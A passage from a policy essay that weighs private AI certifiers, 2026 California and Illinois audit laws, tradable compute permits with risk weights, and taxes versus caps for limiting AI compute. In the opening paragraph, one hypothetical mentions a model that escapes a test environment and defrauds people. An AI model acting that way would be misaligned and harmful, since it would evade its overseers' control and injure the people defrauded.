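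The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm that a model causes without a customer's misuse, for example if it escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken or remove the protection above some level of damage, such as $500 million.

Certification would apply to the whole company, since individual models change too often. The certifier would audit each developer about once a year and could withdraw protection from any that broke its standards. The government would review the certifiers' licences periodically. If it revoked a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients would lose protection. Ball wants several competing certifiers, partly because a single public agency would give every interest group one place to apply pressure.

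How many developers would join depends on how often courts would otherwise hold them liable for what their customers do. If that would be rare, the protection is worth little and a careless developer has no reason to join. The more often it would happen, the more valuable the protection is to developers and the more victims lose by it. Many fraudsters have no assets to collect, so a victim who can't sue the developer may get nothing. In return for the protection, Ball's proposal requires certified developers to meet a heightened standard of care. The public benefits only if that standard prevents more harm than victims lose in compensation.

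Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a developer that no certifier will accept can't lawfully operate, while under Ball's it can continue without the protection. A company confident of winning in court might prefer to go without it.

### What the developer shops for

In both schemes the developer chooses and pays its certifier. The developer will usually want a certificate that is cheap, quick to get and requires few changes to its plans. Some developers might pay extra for a strict certifier to reassure their customers, but a developer that knows its model has problems will prefer a lenient one.

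A certifier would want to keep its clients, and it would have very few. If three certifiers shared the five to ten American frontier developers, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost it a third to a half of its income. The government would see the certifiers' applications and reports and would hear about any disaster, but it couldn't easily tell when a certifier had decided not to run a test.

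Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before 2008. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and American regulators let banks and investment funds rely on those grades. The borrower chose the agency and paid it. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure doesn't prove that the payments distorted the grades, because the fall in house prices also surprised many people who weren't paid by borrowers.

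A better test comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging borrowers. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied corporate bonds that both S&P and Moody's rated between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged borrowers throughout that period. While S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave higher grades to the same bonds. The gap disappeared once S&P also charged borrowers. S&P raised its grades only where it had most reason to please the borrower, on bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality.

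This is good evidence that payment affects judgment, although it concerns one agency's change of policy fifty years ago. Bonds default often enough for outsiders to check the rating agencies' grades eventually, an advantage that AI certifiers would lack.

### How the government should reward certifiers

The government could counter this pressure by paying the certifiers itself. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, use evolutionary game theory to work out how it should pay them. In such models, players copy strategies that have been earning more and occasionally try another.

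The model has 50 certifiers and 50 developers. A careful certifier spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a lax one catches none. Developers see which kind they face before deciding how to behave, so they can be safe always, never, or only when the certifier is careful. In the paper's main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of a disaster that destroys its gains. If the certifier catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe developer.

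Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying. Under a "bounty", the government pays a certifier 1.2 when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays 1.2 for each developer the certifier oversees, but takes the money back if the certifier missed unsafe behaviour. With the paper's formulas and values, the certifier's average profit works out as follows:

| How developers behave | Bounty, careful certifier | Bounty, lax certifier | Vigilant, careful certifier | Vigilant, lax certifier |
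|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the certifier is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row, which covers the bounty, matters most. A careful certifier deters developers from cutting corners and then has nobody to catch, so it bears the cost of 1 and earns nothing. Doubling the bounty wouldn't help, because the certifier still wouldn't collect it. Certifiers therefore become lax, and developers cut corners as they would have without certifiers.

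The vigilant payment rewards a certifier for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. A careful certifier keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while a lax one has to return the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful. But it doesn't keep every certifier careful. When all developers are safe, a lax certifier earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so some certifiers become complacent and unsafe developers can return.

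Bova and colleagues also compare certifiers with a government that regulates developers directly and catches the same 60%. Direct regulation deters unsafe behaviour more reliably, but it also slows developers when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. Certifiers slow developers less in these cases because they stop investing where they can't deter or catch unsafe developers. But the comparison assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add large external harm, which is the main reason for licensing AI, they find that excessive regulation stops being an important concern. That would presumably remove much of the certifiers' advantage.

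Two other assumptions limit the result. The model assumes that the government always discovers what a lax certifier missed, which would require it to monitor frontier models closely itself. It also matches developers with certifiers instead of letting developers choose. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more for a favourable evaluation, but they leave collusion and capture to later work. The paper makes a convincing case against bounties, but it doesn't show that vigilant payments would work when developers can choose their certifiers.

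*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a more direct remedy for shopping around. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors usually tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

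The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A government could make all the same changes for AI. But if it assigned certifiers to developers, certifiers would no longer compete for clients, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that competition to produce better and cheaper tests.

### Revoking a certifier's licence

Advocates reply that the government can revoke a certifier's licence and close it down if it passes dangerous models to please its clients, and that this threat should deter it from doing so. Hadfield and Clark admit that the threat has to be realistic. The government must have enough expertise to recognise bad work, and there must be enough certifiers for clients to switch easily. They suggest that the government might cap each certifier's market share.

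There are probably too few developers to support enough certifiers. If the government closed one of three certifiers, the other two would have to take on its clients at short notice. In Ball's version, revocation would also remove the protection of every client. That gives developers a reason to avoid a disreputable certifier, but officials know that they would be punishing careful companies along with careless ones. A grace period for clients would help.

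Experience with rating agencies suggests that regulators prefer smaller penalties to revoking a licence. A 2006 law lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspend or revoke an agency's registration. In a 2015 settlement over misleading ratings, the commission barred S&P from rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year but let it keep the rest of its business. The government could strengthen the threat to AI certifiers by requiring each to deposit a large sum that it would forfeit for bad work. The certifier would then risk losing money it already has, as well as future fees.

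Revocation also comes after a certifier has failed. That is acceptable for driverless cars, where a run of minor accidents would reveal a bad certifier, but much less reassuring if the first visible failure could be a biological attack.

### What California and Illinois enacted

Two American states enacted parts of such a scheme in 2026:

| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | From when |
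|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Set the criteria for approving certifiers | By 1 January 2028, which the governor has brought forward to 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or carries out a covered AI audit | Register with the agency and meet rules on independence | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |

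SB 813 grew out of Ball's proposal. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. An early draft would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety.

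Neither provision survived in the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. Under that text, an existing agency approves the certifiers, known as independent verification organisations, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite its audit in court, but the other side can still argue that the developer should have done more. Developers therefore have much less reason to seek certification than they would if it gave them immunity from the lawsuit.

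The certifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying only for a pass, but not from hiring a more lenient certifier the following year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing certifiers, and these must consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor cybersecurity and other failings.

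AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors, those who audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The public will be able to report misconduct through the register, according to CalMatters. An executive order of 18 September requires the agency to open the register during 2027, more than a year before registration becomes compulsory.

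CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Under both Californian laws, an outside assessor evaluates the company, but the company still chooses and pays the assessor.

Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had supported, requires large developers to buy an audit every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Illinois doesn't seem to license the auditors, since Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. California will approve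 certifiers but won't require developers to hire them.

Neither state has set the kind of outcome Hadfield and Clark wanted. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A large part of that is whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises less may find the audit easier. The fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. The state may also publish a list of compliant developers, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals might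 care more about being on it than about the fines.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the Californian bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared different rules in each state. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, so an Illinois audit might also count in California.

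California may go further. The September order asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether certifiers should verify frontier developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and place staff inside the companies. Inspectors on the premises would more easily notice when a test had not been run, but working every day with the people they were checking might make them less independent.

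## Tradable permits for computing power

Safety conditions don't limit how much advanced AI there is, whether an official or a private certifier checks them. If a hundred developers pass the tests, all hundred can train models as large as they can afford. A cap with tradable permits sets a limit directly. In the simplest version, a developer only has to hold a permit for each unit of compute it uses, and no official checks whether its models are safe.

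### How trading divides a fixed total

The idea of tradable permits comes from work on water pollution. In *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), the Canadian economist John Dales imagined a public board that decides how much waste a region's waters can take each year, sells rights to discharge that amount, and lets the buyers resell them. A factory that can clean its waste cheaply will do so and sell its rights to one that can't. Trading therefore divides the burden sensibly without the board having to know every factory's costs. The board only has to choose the total and catch anyone who discharges waste without a right.

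David Montgomery proved in a 1972 paper, *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*, that under ideal conditions a competitive permit market meets a pollution limit at the lowest total cost, no matter who holds the permits at the start.

Suppose there are two AI labs, and each extra unit of compute is worth less to a lab than the one before. When the first lab uses x units, its last unit is worth $2(10 − x) million after the cost of chips and electricity. The second lab has fewer customers, and when it uses x units, its last unit is worth $(10 − x) million. With no cap, each lab would stop at 10 units, where another unit is worth nothing, and they would use 20 in total.

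Now the regulator sets a cap of 14 and gives each lab 7 permits, each good for one unit. The first lab's last unit is worth 6 and the second lab's is worth 3, so both gain if the second sells a permit at any price in between. They keep trading until the last unit is worth the same to both. If the first lab uses x, the second uses 14 − x, and

2(10 − x) = 10 − (14 − x)

which gives x = 8. The first lab ends with 8 units and the second with 6, and the price is 4, the value of the last unit to each of them.

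The first lab has bought one permit from the second for 4. The value of compute to the first lab falls from 6 to 4 as it uses the extra unit, so the unit is worth 5 and the lab gains 1. The second lab has given up a unit worth 3.5 to it, so it gains 0.5. Together they gain 1.5, and total compute is still 14.

If the regulator had given all 14 permits to the first lab, that lab would have sold 6 of them and the two would still have ended at 8 and 6. The second lab would simply have been 28 poorer, the value of the 7 permits it didn't receive. (A tax of 4 per unit would also have produced 8 and 6, if the regulator had known to set it at 4.)

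Montgomery's result holds only if there are enough buyers and sellers that none of them can influence the price, and the five to ten American frontier developers may be too few.

### What a risk weight changes

A risk weight is a multiplier that makes a riskier developer hold more permits for the same compute. Suppose evaluators find the first lab's safeguards worse, and the regulator gives that lab a weight of 1.5. At a permit price of p, each unit of compute costs the first lab 1.5p in permits. If the first lab uses x units and the second uses y, the first buys compute until 2(10 − x) = 1.5p, and the second buys until 10 − y = p. Together they need 1.5x + y permits, which must equal 14. The permit price is then about 5.2, and the labs use about 6.1 and 4.8 units.

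| | Permit price | First lab uses | Second lab uses | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cap of 14, no trading | – | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Cap of 14, trading | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, first lab weighted 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| The same, second lab weighted 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.7 |

Total compute falls from 14 to 10.9 because the riskier lab uses up permits faster. The second lab also cuts back, although its weight hasn't changed, because permits have become more expensive and it gains more from selling 2.2 of them than from using them.

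The last row applies a discount to the safer lab instead of a surcharge to the riskier one. Fourteen permits now cover 18.7 units, nearly as much as the labs would use with no cap. With risk weights, the regulator limits weighted compute, and actual compute can end up well above or below that figure. A regulator that gives discounts therefore has to issue fewer permits, unless it is confident that the safer lab's extra compute does little harm.

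A risk weight also gives a lab a reason to improve its safeguards. A weight of 1.5 leaves the first lab about 18 worse off than a weight of 1, so it would spend up to 18 on safeguards that persuaded the evaluators to lower the weight to 1. That is twelve times what the two labs originally gained from trading. But the lab would also spend up to 18 to persuade the evaluators without improving anything. The second lab gains almost 2 from its rival's bad rating, because it sells permits at a higher price, so it has a reason to give the evaluators evidence against its rival.

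### What three proposals would limit

Computing power suits tradable permits unusually well. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large amounts of it are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. Three proposals build on these features, but each limits something different.

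Christoph's proposal is the closest to the example. He would require permits only for high-stakes training runs, which the regulator would identify by their compute and other signs of what the model could do. The regulator would cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would determine the developer's risk weight. A developer could then spend less on permits by investing in security, testing or release controls. At present, those investments are mostly costs that a company in a hurry can postpone.

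Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. He doesn't want officials to watch every run. If a permit costs 4 and the auditors find one missing permit in ten, the fine has to exceed 40. He accepts that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private companies. He suggests no figures for the cap, the threshold or the weights, which would determine how strict the scheme was.

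In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for inference, the computation a model performs when it answers users, but not for training, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research. They want to cut data centre emissions and help academics and small companies compete, and they treat any benefit to safety as secondary. Inference brings in much of the revenue and, according to the studies they cite, contributes disproportionately to emissions. They conservatively estimate that OpenAI alone performs around 10^27 FLOP a year answering prompts.

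The permits would be free, to stop companies from moving abroad, and each company would receive

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, measured by the FLOP it performs, and B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", which the regulator could leave at 1 or reduce for a company that had broken the rules, used dirty energy or behaved like a monopolist. A company that actually needs E units of power per FLOP can then perform A/E FLOP before it has to buy more permits.

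Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 0.9 permits per unit, so each receives 90 permits. The more efficient company needs 0.8 permits per unit, so it uses 80 and sells 10. The other needs 1.0 per unit, so it uses 100 and has to buy those 10. The efficient company earns money at the other's expense, and total computation stays at 200 units.

Bornstein and Bedi's main result is that their system "provably" reduces computation. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x^−k from imperfect performance, where k is a positive constant, and pays a for each FLOP. It does best at

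x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

without permits, and once permits trade at a price of b per FLOP, at

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

The second figure is always smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computation drops from 10 units to about 7.1.

The algebra is correct, but it shows only that companies use less of something when its price goes up. The size of the allocation doesn't appear in the formula, so a company with permits for 10 units sells the spare 2.9, one with permits for 5 buys 2.1, and both use 7.1. The price b is an assumption, whereas a full model would derive it from how scarce permits are. In the example with the benchmark of 0.9, the permits exactly cover what the companies were already doing, so the price could be close to zero and nobody would cut back. A stricter benchmark would create a shortage. The emissions schemes that Bornstein and Bedi cite set their benchmarks at 90% of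 the average or at the level of the best tenth of firms.

The allocation also grows with output, and a stricter benchmark wouldn't fix that. A company that performs an extra FLOP this year will receive more permits later. If its efficiency exactly matches the benchmark and C is 1, those later permits are worth as much as the one it has just used, apart from the delay, and the permit price no longer discourages the extra FLOP at all. Bornstein and Bedi's theorem misses this effect because it covers a single year with a fixed allocation. They distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, which reward companies for beating a baseline but let the total grow. Their scheme looks more like a credit programme. It would probably reward efficiency, which is their main aim, but it would be a poor way to limit the amount of AI in use.

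The third proposal is part of Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. They wrote it mainly as a recommendation, told as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and put off superintelligence until 2040. By the early 2030s, AI and robots are making the economy grow so fast that the countries in the agreement cap the production of both. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year in the total production of robots and compute. It also quotes an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion H100 chips, and a price that year of around $200,000 for a permit for one robot. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, give a slower limit of one doubling a year,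 perhaps because they describe a different stage of the plan.

According to the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction the permits and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox call the compute side cap-and-trade, which implies that buyers could resell the permits. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current annual US GDP. The reviewer on LessWrong thinks the price would be even higher.

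Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that once AI can do all essential work, software becomes plentiful and growth depends on the hardware that runs it, so the owners of compute and robots collect an ever larger share of all income. This is a reason to expect permits to be expensive. A cap on that hardware would make it scarcer, and whoever sold the permits would collect part of that income.

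Plan A's compute cap of 5 billion H100s is enormous by today's standards. Running at full speed, that many chips would take about 20 seconds to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for Salvador's licensing scheme. The cap is meant to slow the economic shock and to stop either side from rebuilding its chip factories quickly if the agreement collapses. Other rules deal with dangerous models. Inspectors check that data centres aren't secretly training more capable systems, and around 2035 the countries almost entirely stop making AI more capable.

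Officials could check this cap by counting the machines, without metering what each one does. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, explains that chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. Customers would need the government's permission to resell chips, so chips would be harder to trade than permits. Phones and laptops would be exempt at first, since training one frontier model on them would require linking an estimated 5–10% of the world's total. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap that too, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

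The reviewer expects dividing the cap between countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal shares per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on what each country already has. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. A factory arm with six joints presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a self-driving lorry or a dishwasher does.

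| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the permits limit | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Power for inference | Production of computing hardware and robots |
| Main purpose | Safer frontier models | Efficiency, access, lower emissions | Slower growth and a stable agreement |
| First owners | Buyers at auction | Existing companies, free | Buyers at auction |
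| How the permits treat risk | A weight for each developer | An optional factor, not based on catastrophic risk | Other rules deal with it |

These differences can put two schemes in conflict. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a temporary pause on new capabilities, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference. Bornstein and Bedi would make companies pay for inference but not for training.

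### What emissions trading achieved

The first large permit market, which Congress created in 1990, covered sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. It started with the dirtiest stations in 1995 and covered nearly all the others from 2000. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions, and a station could save unused permits for later years. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions. Almost every company complied. Any company that was short of permits paid a fine of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the shortfall the following year.

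Emissions from power stations fell from about 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the stations burned more coal. By 2010 they had fallen to about 5 million, well under the final cap of 8.95 million, though later regulations and cheap natural gas contributed to that. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, who reviewed the programme in 2013, report that it cost at least 15% and perhaps as much as 90% less than conventional regulation would have. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly what Congress would have done instead. Luck also helped, because earlier deregulation of the railways had made it cheap to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. The permit system let power companies take advantage of this, whereas a rule requiring every station to install a particular filter would not have.

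The market collapsed as the price of a permit fell from well over $1,000 in 2005 to less than $1 in 2012. A federal court had struck down one set of rules in 2008, and the regulations that followed made each state meet its own tighter limit, so permits from other states were of little use. Companies that had saved permits as an investment lost nearly all of their value, even though the law that created the permits had not changed. An AI developer that bought compute permits years in advance would run the same risk if Congress later passed stricter safety rules.

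Europe's carbon market had its worst trouble at the start. National governments handed out the permits for 2005–07 using forecasts that relied on the industries themselves for much of their data. The first verified emissions figures, published in April 2006, showed that firms had received about 4% more permits than they needed. The price fell from around €30 a tonne to less than half that within weeks, and it was close to zero by the end of 2007 because firms couldn't carry those permits over into the next period.

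After the 2008 financial crisis, factories produced less, and a second surplus of roughly 2 billion permits built up, enough to cover about a year's emissions. The price was below €5 for much of 2013. Regulators then withheld permits from auction, and from 2019 an automatic reserve removed part of the surplus every year. In February 2023 the price briefly passed €100.

Researchers who have tried to isolate the market's effect find that it caused part of the 47% fall that Christoph cites. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had cut emissions by more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or nearly 4% of the EU's total, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside the scheme with similar ones outside it, and found that the regulated firms cut their emissions by 14–16% with no detectable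 loss of output.

These markets are good evidence that a cap works when officials can measure what they are capping, and that companies find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect. Europe's experience also suggests that a new AI regulator would issue too many permits, because it would have to rely on developers' forecasts of how much compute they needed. For AI, though, the companies' ingenuity could be a drawback. A power company that finds a cheap way to comply still emits less sulphur, but a developer might comply by finding an algorithm that produces the same dangerous model with less compute.

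### A unit of compute is not a unit of harm

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from Portugal. A permit trade between the two therefore changes who emits but not the total damage. Trading compute permits can change the harm, because the same 10^25 FLOP could train a model that predicts the weather or one that hacks into banks. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation among several.

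In the two-lab example, suppose each unit of compute causes expected external harm of 5 at the first lab and 2 at the second. Total expected harm is 70 with no cap, and 49 with a cap of 14 and no trading. Trading then moves one unit from the safer lab to the riskier one, which makes the labs 1.5 better off but raises the expected harm to everyone else by 3, to 52.

Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing, and these numbers support him, since a harm of 52 is much lower than 70. But the cap accounts for all of that reduction, and trading reverses a little of it. Trading would have reduced the harm if the safer lab had bid more for permits, as it might if hospitals and banks paid extra for a developer they trusted. But a lab that skips safety tests spends less on each model and releases it sooner, so an extra unit of compute is worth more to it. Without risk weights,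 I expect this second effect to be stronger in a race, though there is no permit market for AI in which to test this.

The sulphur market tested this objection. Sulphur dioxide does most of its damage to people who live downwind, so a ton from a station near the cities of the East is much worse than a ton from an isolated one in the West, but the law let companies trade permits one for one across the country. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018) studied the year 2002 and estimated that the programme had saved about $240 million in compliance costs, compared with a uniform emissions standard. They also estimated that health damage was about $2.4 billion higher than if every station had kept to its own permits, or about ten times the saving, because permits had moved from western stations to eastern ones. The programme as a whole still did far more good than harm, since it cut total emissions so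 much.

Montgomery had already worked out a solution for pollutants of this kind. The regulator issues separate permits for each place where it measures the air, and a factory upwind of three towns needs permits for all three, in proportion to how much of its smoke reaches each one. For AI, the regulator might issue separate permits for the risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks and so on. The proportions would be hard to set, because meteorologists can calculate how much of the sulphur from an Ohio chimney will fall on New York, but nobody can yet say how much a training run adds to the chance of a biological attack.

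The danger from compute, unlike the damage from pollution, can also depend on how the total is divided. Ten factories that emit one tonne each do the same damage as one factory that emits ten, but ten small training runs may produce ten unremarkable models, while one run with the same total compute, and so the same number of permits, may produce the most capable model in the world. If the greatest danger comes from the largest run, a market that lets a developer buy permits from its rivals makes that run larger. In the example, trading raised the biggest user's compute from 7 to 8 while the total stayed the same. A regulator could limit the size of any single run as well as the total, but this would reduce the flexibility that trading was meant to provide.

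### Who sets the weights

Risk weights are meant to correct for this. In the example, the first lab's compute does two and a half times as much harm as the second's, so its weight should be 2.5 if the second lab's is 1. But the regulator would have no such harm figures, only a report from evaluators who had tested the models for some dangerous abilities, read the company's security policy and talked to its staff. Two developers with similar safeguards could easily get different weights from different evaluators, and if the permit price were high enough to matter, the difference could be worth a lot of money.

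Banking regulators have used risk weights since the late 1980s, and Christoph cites them as a precedent. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, and the part is larger for riskier loans. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home mortgages. It needed only $1.60 to hold $100 of a security that another firm had made from similar mortgages, if a rating agency gave the security a top grade. This encouraged banks to buy these securities, and they bought a lot of them. Many of the top grades from 2006 turned out to be wrong, and the banks had too little capital to absorb the losses.

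Something similar could happen with compute. Lenient evaluations would most benefit developers whose models were worse than they looked, and the permits they saved would let them train more. They might also concentrate on the abilities that evaluators knew how to test and neglect the rest. Private certifiers create the same problem, but it is stronger here because every small reduction in a risk weight is worth money, whereas a certificate is usually pass or fail.

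After the crisis, bank regulators kept risk weights but limited the discounts. Under a 2017 international agreement, a large bank that calculates risk with its own models can't use them to push its total below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. An AI regulator could go further and set a minimum weight of 1, with higher weights for developers that evaluators found worrying. Total compute could then never exceed the cap, however generous the evaluators were. But a developer that had already reached a weight of 1 would gain nothing from making its models safer.

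## How tight the limit should be

The two-lab example began with an unexplained cap of 14 units. A regulator that knew everything would set the cap where one more unit of compute does as much expected harm to outsiders as it is worth to the labs. At 14 units, the last unit is worth 4 to the labs, so 14 is the right cap if every unit causes expected external harm of 4, whichever lab uses it. A harm of 2 per unit would raise the right cap to 17 units, and a harm of 8 would lower it to 8 units.

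Nobody has a credible figure of this kind for AI. The regulator would also have to guess what compute is worth to developers, who have an incentive to exaggerate it. Any limit will therefore be wrong to some extent, and the regulator should prefer the kind of limit whose errors do the least damage.

### Taxes and caps compared

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the choice between a tax and a cap in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax fixes the price of an activity and lets the amount vary, while a cap does the reverse.

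Suppose the regulator sets either a cap of 14 or a tax of 4, and then a new product makes every unit worth 2 more to both labs than it expected. Under the cap, the labs still use 14 units and the permit price rises to 6. Under the tax, they expand to 17 units. The cost of each mistake depends on how harm grows with compute:

| Expected harm | Best amount of compute | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
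|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every unit | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 for the 14th unit, then 2 more for each further unit | 14.75 | 0.75 | 6.75 |

When harm per unit is constant, the labs ought to expand as compute becomes more valuable, and the tax lets them. When harm per unit rises steeply, they ought to add less than one unit, so the cap is slightly too strict and the tax is much too loose.

Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the tax over the cap:

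Δ = σ²(v − h) / 2v²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about what compute is worth, v is how fast the value of a unit falls as the labs use more, and h is how fast its harm rises. In the example, v is 2/3. If errors of +2 and −2 are equally likely, σ² is 4, and Δ is 3 when h is 0 and −6 when h is 2, which matches the table. The tax is better when v is larger than h, and the cap is better when h is larger.

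Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because neither a fixed tax nor a fixed cap responds to it. Robert Stavins pointed out in 1996 that it does matter if it is correlated with the other uncertainty, which here is how much compute is worth to developers. The two are probably correlated for AI, since a discovery that makes compute unexpectedly valuable may well make models unexpectedly dangerous too. A tax would then let developers expand just when their models had become more dangerous, which is a reason to prefer a cap.

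### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

A catastrophe looks like the ideal case for a cap, since the harm is negligible up to some point and enormous beyond it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause harm of 80 and happens if total compute passes a threshold. Experts know the threshold lies between 14 and 18 units and think every point in that range is equally likely. Each unit above 14 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, or 20 in expected harm, which is far more than the unit is worth to a lab. A cap of 14 avoids the danger. With a tax of 4 and the unexpectedly high demand, the labs use 17 units and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

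If the experts know much less, and the threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 30, each unit in that range adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it, or 4 in expected harm. Expected harm per unit is constant across the range, so the tax is better by Weitzman's formula. The usual argument that catastrophes call for caps therefore depends on the regulator knowing roughly where the danger starts, which it doesn't for AI.

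A large enough loss can restore the argument for a cap. At 14 units, the labs in this second case already run a 20% risk of catastrophe, which few people would accept if the catastrophe were human extinction. If the loss were 400 instead of 80, each unit above 10 would add 20 to the expected harm, and the labs should stop at 10. A cap can set that limit directly. A tax would have to be high enough to hold the labs to 10 units in the year of greatest demand, so it would restrict them needlessly in every other year.

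Starting with a low cap also makes mistakes easier to correct. The regulator can issue more permits the next year if the cap proves too strict, though some systems will have been delayed. Tightening a loose cap may mean taking permits back from companies that paid for them, and in the worst case the regulator discovers the mistake too late to prevent harm.

### Taxes on tokens, compute and data

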